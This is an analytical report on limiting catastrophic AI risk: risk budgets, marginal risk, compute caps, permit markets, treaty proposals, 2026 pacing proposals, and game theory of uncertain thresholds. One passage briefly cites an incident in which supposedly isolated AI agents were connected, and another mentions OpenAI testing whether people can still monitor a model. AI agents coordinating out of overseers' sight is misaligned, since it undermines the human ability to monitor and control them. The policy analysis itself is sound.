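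AI has few of these advantages. Nobody can break a model into parts with known failure rates, and a new model may replace it within months. Harm can occur anywhere in the world. The period over which to measure risk is also hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but a terrorist group might take several years to develop a weapon with a model's help.

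Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) regarded numerical risk modelling as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. For AI, they recommended systematic modelling without numbers where numerical modelling fails. Even US nuclear regulators use their safety goals mostly to judge which new requirements to impose on plants in general. This resembles the indirect role Koessler and colleagues propose for AI.

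A nuclear limit applies to each plant in each year, so it isn't a finite budget either. It doesn't restrict how many plants a country builds or how long they run. Society can accept this because an accident at one plant leaves almost everyone alive to learn from it. If an accident could end humanity, the total risk over all plants and years would matter, as it does in Ord's budget.

Some regulators demand much lower probabilities for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, but only a one in a billion chance of one that kills 1,000. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths, which it was never meant for, would give a limit of about 2 × 10⁻²³ per year. No test could show that an AI system was that safe, and nuclear practice has no other figure for extinction that governments could adopt.

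Rocket launches are a better example of dividing a total. US authorities used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which let operators accept more of one hazard in return for less of another. This works because the authorities know the main hazards and can estimate each in the same unit.

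### Counting only what each model adds

For dangers that AI worsens but didn't create, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase a model causes over some baseline. They want developers to state this increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

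There is a good case for judging a new model by the risk it adds. If it gives an attacker no more help than models anyone can already download, blocking it prevents no attacks and deprives other users of its benefits. A developer also can't remove the risk that other companies have created. A new model might even lower the total risk if people switch to it from one with weaker safeguards.

Counting only the increase also avoids counting the same danger twice. Suppose any one of ten equally capable models would raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1% to 2%. All ten together might raise it only to about 2%, because an attacker needs just one of them. Attributing a full percentage point to each model would give a total increase of ten points, when the actual increase might be only about one.

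A limit on the risk added by each new model still lets the total risk grow if each model is a little more dangerous than the last. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1%, and a regulator lets each new model raise it by up to 0.2 percentage points. If each model raises it by 0.1 points, every model passes, but after twenty models the chance is 3%. If the regulator had applied the same limit to the total increase since the start, the third model would have failed.

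The result therefore depends on the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues say it is often unclear which baseline to use. It could be the risk without any current AI, the risk with competitors' models, or the risk with the company's own earlier models as well. In the last case, a company can raise its own baseline in small steps.

Including models that competitors are expected to release is worse still. Two companies planning equally dangerous models could each argue that the other's is coming anyway, so its own adds no risk. Both would release their models, and neither would count the increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could become reckless partly because they expect their competitors to be.

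Bostrom argues that a developer can add to the risk from a dangerous technology even if somebody else would have built it anyway. The developer's work at least affects when the technology arrives, or there would be no point in doing it. If the technology carries a substantial risk every month until defences are ready, releasing it one month earlier adds a month of that risk.

Power stations would pass a marginal test too. One that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 40 years adds about 0.00009 °C of warming at a TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. No regulator would refuse permission to any single power station over an amount that small. The carbon budget deals with this by adding up emissions from every source from a fixed date.

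A regulator could do the same for AI by measuring how much risk each model adds beyond that from models already available, then keeping a running total. The total would be accurate as long as each measurement was. But if an evaluator can't distinguish an increase of 0.1 percentage points from no increase, then after twenty models the regulator won't know whether the yearly chance of an attack is still 1% or has risen to 3%.

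## Which quantity do proposed limits on AI restrict?

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company executives have proposed limits on four aspects of AI: how fast training runs grow, how much compute all developers use together, how large or capable a single system can be, and how much computing capacity people can install. Two limits can therefore both be measured in FLOP and still allow very different systems.

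### A limit on growth

A 2023 proposal took the Paris Agreement as its model. Its author thought that the 2 °C limit had helped people with different policies work towards the same goal, and wanted a similar number for AI. Under the proposal, the largest training runs could grow by no more than 58% a year until 2050. At the time they were growing about threefold a year. The rule for any year is:

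log₁₀(footprint) < 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

A model's footprint is roughly the FLOP used to train it, including the training of any earlier model it builds on. The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, so it rises a hundredfold every decade.

GPT-4 is commonly estimated to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which has a logarithm of 25.3. The right-hand side of the formula is 25.2 in 2028 and 25.4 in 2029, so nobody could have trained a model of that size until 2029, six years after OpenAI released GPT-4. (The proposal itself used an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a limit that rises continuously, which gave March 2029.)

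One critic objected that climate targets don't include a fixed rise in temperature every decade, and preferred to halt development until researchers understood AI better. The objection is sound, because a climate rule that allowed, say, 0.2 °C of warming every decade would slow warming but never end it. The author replied that the proposal's own figure of 0.2 was meant for coordination, and the proposal deliberately gave no reason for choosing it. A limit on speed is easiest to justify if safety improves with time, as in the example of a danger threshold that rises by 5 points a year.

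The suggested way of measuring footprints would make the rule much stricter than it looks. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r, the footprint of every model that uses it grows by a factor of r. If methods became three times as efficient each year, developers would have to cut the actual FLOP in their largest runs by almost half every year to stay within the limit. If methods became six times as efficient, the yearly cut would be about three quarters. The author left open whether to adopt this measure.

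### A cap on the total, with permits to trade

The European Union has capped the total emissions of many power stations and factories since 2005. Companies need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can trade these permits.

Suppose two factories must each cut 100 tonnes. The first can do it for €20 a tonne and the second for €80, so separate cuts would cost €10,000 in total. If the first factory instead cuts 200 tonnes and sells its 100 spare permits to the second, the cuts cost €4,000 and have the same effect on warming.

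In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes a similar market for AI training. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for that compute and could trade them. Random audits and escalating penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

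The permits would also be weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the likelihood of misuse, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. This would give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Christoph compares the weighting to banking rules that require more capital for riskier lending.

He reports that emissions covered by the EU scheme have fallen by about 47%, although governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. Other climate policies contributed to that fall, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of trading alone. But the scheme does show that a permit system can recover from issuing too many permits if regulators later tighten the cap.

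Christoph warns against taking the carbon comparison too far, since "compute is not harm". For example, trading permits can make the largest training run bigger without changing total compute. If ten companies each hold permits for 10²⁶ FLOP, each can train one model with that much compute. If nine of them sell their permits to the tenth, it can train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that tenfold increase adds about 0.39 points of capability, or about 70% of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

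Companies would have reason to make this sale whenever one large model was worth more than ten smaller ones. Even if trade were banned, they could still combine their permits by merging or training a model together. A single company could also save up enough permits for a very large training run if permits carried over from one period to the next.

### Would a per-run cap or risk weights repair it?

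A per-run cap would prevent this outcome. If no run could exceed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company that bought all the permits could train five models at that limit but not one model with 10²⁷ FLOP.

The protection would then come from the per-run cap, which would work just as well without permits. The aggregate cap would still be useful if every large run carried its own chance of catastrophe, because it would limit the number of runs. If the risk depended only on the most capable system, the aggregate cap would raise costs and add little protection.

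Both caps need a rule for adding up the stages of training. Christoph lists splitting work to stay below thresholds as a serious design problem. Training ten separate small models instead of one large one loses most of the benefit of scale, but a developer could train one model in ten stages, each below the threshold, and get much the same result as from a single large run. A regulator therefore has to count the total compute behind each finished model rather than the compute in each stage.

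Christoph's risk weights don't solve the problem of concentration either, because they depend on safeguards and misuse rather than on the size of the training run. They could make it worse. If a careful developer needed only half the usual permits, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would let it train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A regulator could instead make the weight rise with size. Here is one possible rule, in which the exponent θ (theta) sets how steeply it rises:

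permits needed = FLOP × (FLOP ÷ 10²⁶)^θ

Under this rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP always needs permits for 10²⁶ FLOP. The table gives the largest run one company could do if it bought all ten companies' permits.

| θ | Largest run | Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting by size) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 times |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6 times |

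When θ is 1, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need permits for 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times as many as exist. Size weights can therefore discourage concentration, but the regulator would need to know how quickly danger grows with run size in order to choose θ. If θ is very high, the rule is effectively a per-run cap. The regulator would also have to set the weight before training, when there is no model to test.

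Even a well-designed permit system wouldn't amount to a carbon budget, because the regulator would issue new permits for each period.

### Three caps on a single system

Other proposals limit individual systems directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP to follow safety rules. The treaty would also ban human-level AI, regardless of the compute used.

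*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any output of an AI model, and a second limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a system runs. Companies would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes another cap. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP.

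| | Miotti | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Extra duties from | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the cap | banned | none at the time | people may keep using them |
| Limit on running models | only the ban above | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | none on the speed |
| Changes to the cap | reviewed yearly, expected to fall | "adjustable as appropriate" | members can change it |

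The highest of these caps is a thousand times the lowest. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to about 1.16 points, slightly more than the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes other proposed limits. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and set a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and others define their limits by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk instead of compute.

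The numbers differ so much because there is no equivalent of the TCRE that relates FLOP to danger. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low threshold because setting it too high could be disastrous. Aguirre chose a number larger than the compute used in any training run at the time and expects to revise it as people learn how capability grows with compute.

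Miotti's treaty bans possessing and using systems above the threshold as well as building them. Since GPT-4 was already over the limit, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. The longer 2025 version of *An International Agreement* would let people keep existing models, because between 50 and 100 had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and many had already been downloaded. It would ban any post-training of these models above 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large improvements.

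The definition of a FLOP also affects what a limit covers. Miotti counts 32-bit operations. The number of bits sets how precisely a computer stores each number, and developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, the treaty wouldn't count that work.

Aguirre's speed limit fills a gap in the other two proposals, because people can get more out of a model by using more compute to run it. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. He applies it to a system of connected models, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting the work among many agents. But inspectors would have to know which agents were connected, and the supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident show how hard that could be.

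None of the three proposals limits the number of systems. The world's AI chips at the end of March 2026 could have run about 200 systems at Aguirre's maximum speed.

In *Taking control*, a paper written for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Miotti makes one exception to the cap. A Multinational AGI Consortium could do research above 10²⁴ FLOP in a secure laboratory. The cap would limit the capability of systems elsewhere, but the most advanced system in the world could keep improving. The consortium would also decide when to change the cap, so the only organisation allowed to exceed the limit would control it for everyone else.

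### Lowering a cap, and raising it again

A fixed cap becomes weaker as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Miotti therefore expects countries to lower the thresholds over time, at conferences held at least once a year. Aguirre also accepts that tighter limits may become necessary, or that compute may stop being a useful measure.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement meant to keep each FLOP from yielding more capability over time. It would restrict research that improves general AI systems, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. If this worked, a given amount of compute would produce about the same capability in 2040 as in 2026. Compute would then be a little more like carbon dioxide, though the amounts used in separate training runs still wouldn't add up to one dangerous system.

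They call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute limit would fail without them. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow, and they expect compliance to be easier to check because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Still, a new idea is much harder to detect than a data centre, and one breakthrough could undo years of enforcement.

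Progress in safety gives countries a reason to raise the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when they should do so. He reviewed several arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Paris Agreement, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

Finke wants the condition for raising the limit to reflect the real level of risk and be easy to verify, but these aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not depend on the level of risk, and developers could spend the time preparing a large training run for the day the limit expires. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not accept its judgement. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit.

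A compute cap needs a procedure for deciding when to allow more compute, even if the original limit was correct, because safety research might make an additional training run harmless. Scientists also revise carbon budgets as their estimates improve, but no research will make another tonne of carbon dioxide harmless.

### Limits on installed capacity

Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

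This rule limits how many chips people can gather in secret but doesn't cap the total number in the world. Companies could still build huge data centres if inspectors could see how they used them. The rule supports the cap on training and wouldn't reduce the number of models people could run.

Local opposition restricts capacity more directly. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that such opposition blocked or delayed about 75 US data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Electricity bills are one of the main complaints. Such delays may slow AI development, but they are a crude way to reduce catastrophic risk. A cancelled data centre might have served harmless products, and a developer can still train a dangerous model by diverting existing chips from serving customers.

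### Compute thresholds already in law

Current laws restrict less than any of these proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology improves.

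California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. These developers must publish information about their new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

The EU and Californian laws add up the compute that goes into one model, and California explicitly includes later fine-tuning. This stops a developer from avoiding the rules by training in stages. But neither law adds up compute across models or sets a maximum. A company that trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP would have much the same duties as one that used just over 10²⁶.

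How much these duties reduce risk depends on how seriously companies take them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He thinks companies could easily write risk reports that meet a legal requirement but reveal little. A hard cap would leave less room for such minimal compliance, but it would also block models that would have been harmless.

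### The 2026 calls to pace development

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss limiting the speed of their own work. In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, but Scientific American said the proposal had few specifics.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause or name a quantity to limit. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

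Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay of 12 September. He aims to slow the "rate of capabilities advancement" so that risk prevention can keep up (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*). He also calls for regulation that keeps capabilities "in balance with safety" (quoted in *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary in The American Conservative).

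A regulator applying this literally would have to measure how fast both capabilities and safety were improving. Imperfect indices of capability exist, but nobody has a comparable scale for safety. The first of Amodei's three steps avoids this problem by placing independent evaluators inside companies, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Evaluators can notice trouble without calculating a safe speed. The later steps, coordination within the industry and then between countries, would need some agreement on what to slow down.

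The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September doesn't set a binding limit. It describes controls and audits that each company "should" adopt, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the accord legally requires the companies to change their behaviour.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a more specific limit, a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The delay would give people time to study the new model. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

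This limits how often one generation of AI can help build the next. For simplicity, the table assumes that no work on the next model starts until the period ends.

| Time needed to develop a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 models a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait makes little difference at first but becomes the main limit if AI speeds up its own development. With a 60-day wait, a company could produce no more than about six generations a year, however quickly its systems worked. The real slowdown would be smaller than in the table, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

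A waiting period doesn't limit how much more capable each new model can be. A company could respond by making fewer, larger improvements, which would give people less chance to learn from intermediate systems. Amodei's other proposals, including independent tests and a power to block dangerous models, would have to address this problem. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei pays too little attention to controlling the officials who would hold that power.

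Other versions of pacing restrict the inputs to AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers limits on companies' compute or on their use of AI to automate research. It distinguishes these from rules that only delay public releases, since a company can keep improving a model before releasing it.

The effect of a compute limit depends on whether it applies once or keeps tightening. On Ho and colleagues' scale, halving the compute a company uses for a training run lowers capability by about 0.12 points, or roughly two and a half months of recent progress. If compute then grew as fast as before, the company would stay about two and a half months behind its original path. To slow progress permanently, the limit would have to reduce the growth rate, as the Paris-style target would.

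*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, considers a form of pacing that would restrict how companies use resources rather than how much they use in total. If automated AI research passed a threshold at which it was likely to pose severe risks, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. Companies might then use the same number of FLOP more safely. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so for now they recommend preparation, such as giving governments more information about automated research.

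OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposes "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity compares models with one another, and the statement doesn't explain how to place people on the same scale.

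US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would ban superintelligent AI. Like OpenAI's proposal, it would limit each system individually, but it is meant to be permanent. The ban would require a workable test for when AI is "too powerful for humans to control", preferably one that regulators could apply before a company built the system.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. The frontier is the highest capability any company has reached so far, so Anthropic's delay slows it only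 if no other company trains a better model first.

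## How does cooperation change when one developer can cross the threshold for everyone?

A rival can cancel the benefit of one AI company's delay by crossing the threshold itself, but a country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions reduces warming even if other countries do nothing. Suppose every country stopped emitting except one that releases 2% of the present 42 Gt a year. That country would add about 0.004 °C of warming in a decade, and the other countries' cuts would still prevent nearly all the warming that present emissions would cause in that time.

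Suppose nine of ten AI developers stop below a dangerous level of capability and the tenth carries on. If one system above that level is enough to cause a catastrophe, the other nine have at best delayed it.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and disease eradication as examples, and asks whether AI safety is another. Companies have reason to underinvest in it, because they pay for their own safety measures while everyone, including competitors, benefits.

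How hard it is to supply a public good depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally added the efforts together, and described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort determines the result. His example is a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dyke on their own land, and the sea floods everyone if the weakest stretch breaks. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest effort counts.

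The economist Scott Barrett later added mutual restraint, where the good depends on countries not doing something, and coordination, where it depends on them all doing the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied his classes to superintelligence. It treated technical safety research as a single best effort, because one country's solution could serve everyone. It treated a promise not to seize the benefits of superintelligence as mutual restraint. Other AI problems fit the classes too:

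| Class | What the result depends on | Familiar example | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | everyone's total | cutting carbon dioxide | reducing ordinary accidents across many systems |
| Weakest link | the smallest effort | eradicating a disease | protecting equally dangerous models from theft |
| Best shot | the largest effort | deflecting an asteroid | discovering a safety method |
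| Mutual restraint | everyone holding back | banning nuclear tests | staying below a capability ceiling |
| Coordination | everyone choosing the same thing | standards for oil tankers | agreeing on one test of capability |

A capability ceiling is also a weakest-link problem. If T is the dangerous level and c₁ to cₙ are the developers' capabilities, then:

world's safety margin = T − largest c = smallest of (T − c₁, …, T − cₙ)

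The developer with the smallest margin therefore sets the margin for the world. Security against misuse can work the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that one company's strong protections help little if attackers can use a competitor's vulnerable system.

Safety research fits the best-shot class only until someone finds a method that works. After that, every developer of dangerous systems has to use it, so safety becomes a weakest-link problem again. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety methods also make AI more capable, so a country may not want to share them with its rivals.

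*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in laboratory games free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Under the weakest-link rule, free riders harm themselves, as when someone who neglects their stretch of a dyke floods their own house. This is mildly encouraging for AI, but only if developers believe the danger is real. A developer who doubts it, or who expects large profits from going further, may not see the ceiling as protection.

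### Climate thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of a threshold makes people cooperate. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and had them play a game in groups of ten without telling them it was about climate.

Each player had €11 to spend and another €20 that they couldn't spend but could lose. They could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The two kinds of chips stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

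Before buying chips, players made a non-binding proposal for a group target and a non-binding pledge of their own. In some games, the organisers spun a computerised wheel after everyone had bought their chips to set the threshold, the loss or both. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Loss | Average proposal | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
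| 150 chips | €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 chips | €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold halved the number of chips players bought, even though they proposed higher targets, while uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of success. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four failed when the wheel was spun. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had bought far fewer than pledged.

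### Why knowing the threshold matters

The payoffs explain the difference. When the threshold is 150, players who each buy 15 chips spend €6 and finish with €32.50. If one of them buys nothing, the group has 135 chips, and that player finishes with €22.75. Cheating saves €6 but brings on the €15 loss, so nobody needs to police the agreement. Barrett had already concluded from theory that a climate treaty can hold without any other punishment if avoiding a known threshold is worth enough to each country. Countries still need to trust one another, since none has a reason to pay for a target that the others will miss.

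When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is safe only if it buys 200 chips. Players who each buy all 20 spend €11 and finish with €30. But a player who skips the ten expensive chips saves €10, gives up €0.50 in group payments and raises the risk of losing €15 by only ten percentage points, finishing with €38 on average. Every player has the same incentive, and if they all skip the expensive chips, the group has 100 chips and each player finishes with €20.

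In general, skipping one expensive chip saves €0.95 after the lost payment. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, it also adds 1 ÷ R to the risk. Cheating therefore pays when:

R > 15 ÷ 0.95 = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with ranges on both sides of that line.

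| Range of possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145–155 games each had at least a 30% chance of success. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation. (The paper reports 500 players, but the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same games.)

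Better information about a threshold can arrive too late to be fully useful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120. Others knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and some of these learned a narrower range halfway through. At least $120 was raised by 90% of the groups that knew the target, but by only 30% of those that knew just the full range throughout. Among groups that learned halfway through that the range was $84–156, the figure was only 40%. It was 70% when the narrower range was $108–132, although with ten groups of each kind that improvement could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups raised $132, the amount that would have guaranteed meeting the target.

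By these standards the outlook for AI is poor. Proposed compute caps differ by a factor of 1,000, while cooperation in Magdeburg collapsed when the threshold was uncertain by about 7% either way. But the dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If each player had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would have been at 105 chips, and cheating wouldn't have paid even if the threshold could have been anywhere from 100 to 200. A developer could lose everything it has in an AI catastrophe, which might deter it even if the threshold is very uncertain.

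That argument requires developers to agree that there is something to fear. The students all knew that a threshold existed and what the odds were, but leading AI researchers disagree about both.

### When one actor is enough

Players in the experiments could also make up for someone who didn't cooperate. If one player refused to buy any chips, the other nine could still reach 150 by buying about 17 each. With a capability ceiling, extra caution by nine developers can't make up for a tenth who crosses it.

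One developer's ability to cross the AI threshold for everyone might not matter if everyone knew exactly where the threshold was. A developer who crossed it would destroy itself along with everyone else, so it would have reason to stop whether or not its rivals did. The danger would come from mistakes in measurement and from anyone who wanted a catastrophe.

An uncertain threshold brings back the temptation. Imagine two developers deciding whether to take a step that carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, whether one of them takes it or both do. Each values what it would lose at 100, so the risk costs it 10. Advancing alone brings in 15, and advancing together brings in 5 each. The table gives one developer's result (the numbers are invented):

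| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Advance | 5 | −5 |

Each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and end up at −5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the competition between countries over AI as one.

If each developer values its loss at 200 instead, the table changes:

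| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −20 |
| Advance | −5 | −15 |

Now each developer prefers to hold back as long as the other does. An agreement could last without penalties, but a credible rumour of a secret training run could end it. A developer that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, so inspections that show nobody is cheating would help more than fines.

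Penalties could help in the case shown in the first table. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If losing chip supplies or customers lowered a developer's payoff from advancing by 6, holding back would be better in both columns. The penalty has to deter the developer beforehand, because it is of no use after a catastrophe.

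Real developers also make this choice repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In its model, the firms can change speed at any time, the frontier is the higher of their two capabilities, and the safe level rises at a fixed rate. Repetition lets each firm slow down on condition that the other does, which neither table allows for. This works only if a firm can detect its rival speeding up before the rival crosses the threshold.

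### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if all developers cared only about the common good, one of them could still cross the threshold. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. The member with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, brought in a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

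Suppose five developers are deciding whether to train the same powerful model. The true risk of catastrophe is 10%, and each would go ahead only if it believed the risk was below 5%. They estimate the risk at 12%, 9%, 14%, 4% and 11%. The average estimate is exactly right and four of the developers hold back, but the one that estimated 4% trains the model.

If each of n developers independently has a chance p of underestimating the risk by that much, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated risks. Bostrom and colleagues use an example in which p is about 16%.

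| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With emissions, these errors would partly cancel out. Countries that underestimate the danger emit too much and countries that overestimate it emit too little, so the total depends on something like the average opinion, while the running maximum of capability depends on the most extreme one. Developers that share their evidence will disagree less, which lowers the figures in the table, but they may then all make the same mistake.

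One remedy is for each developer to ask why the others have held back, and to demand a wider margin of safety the more developers there are. Another is to let the group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept the suspension until a 1975 conference at Asilomar produced guidelines.

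Giving every member of a group a veto can cause the opposite problem. If a treaty required unanimous consent to raise a compute cap, the most pessimistic government would decide, and the cap might stay in place long after it stopped being useful. A majority vote avoids both problems.

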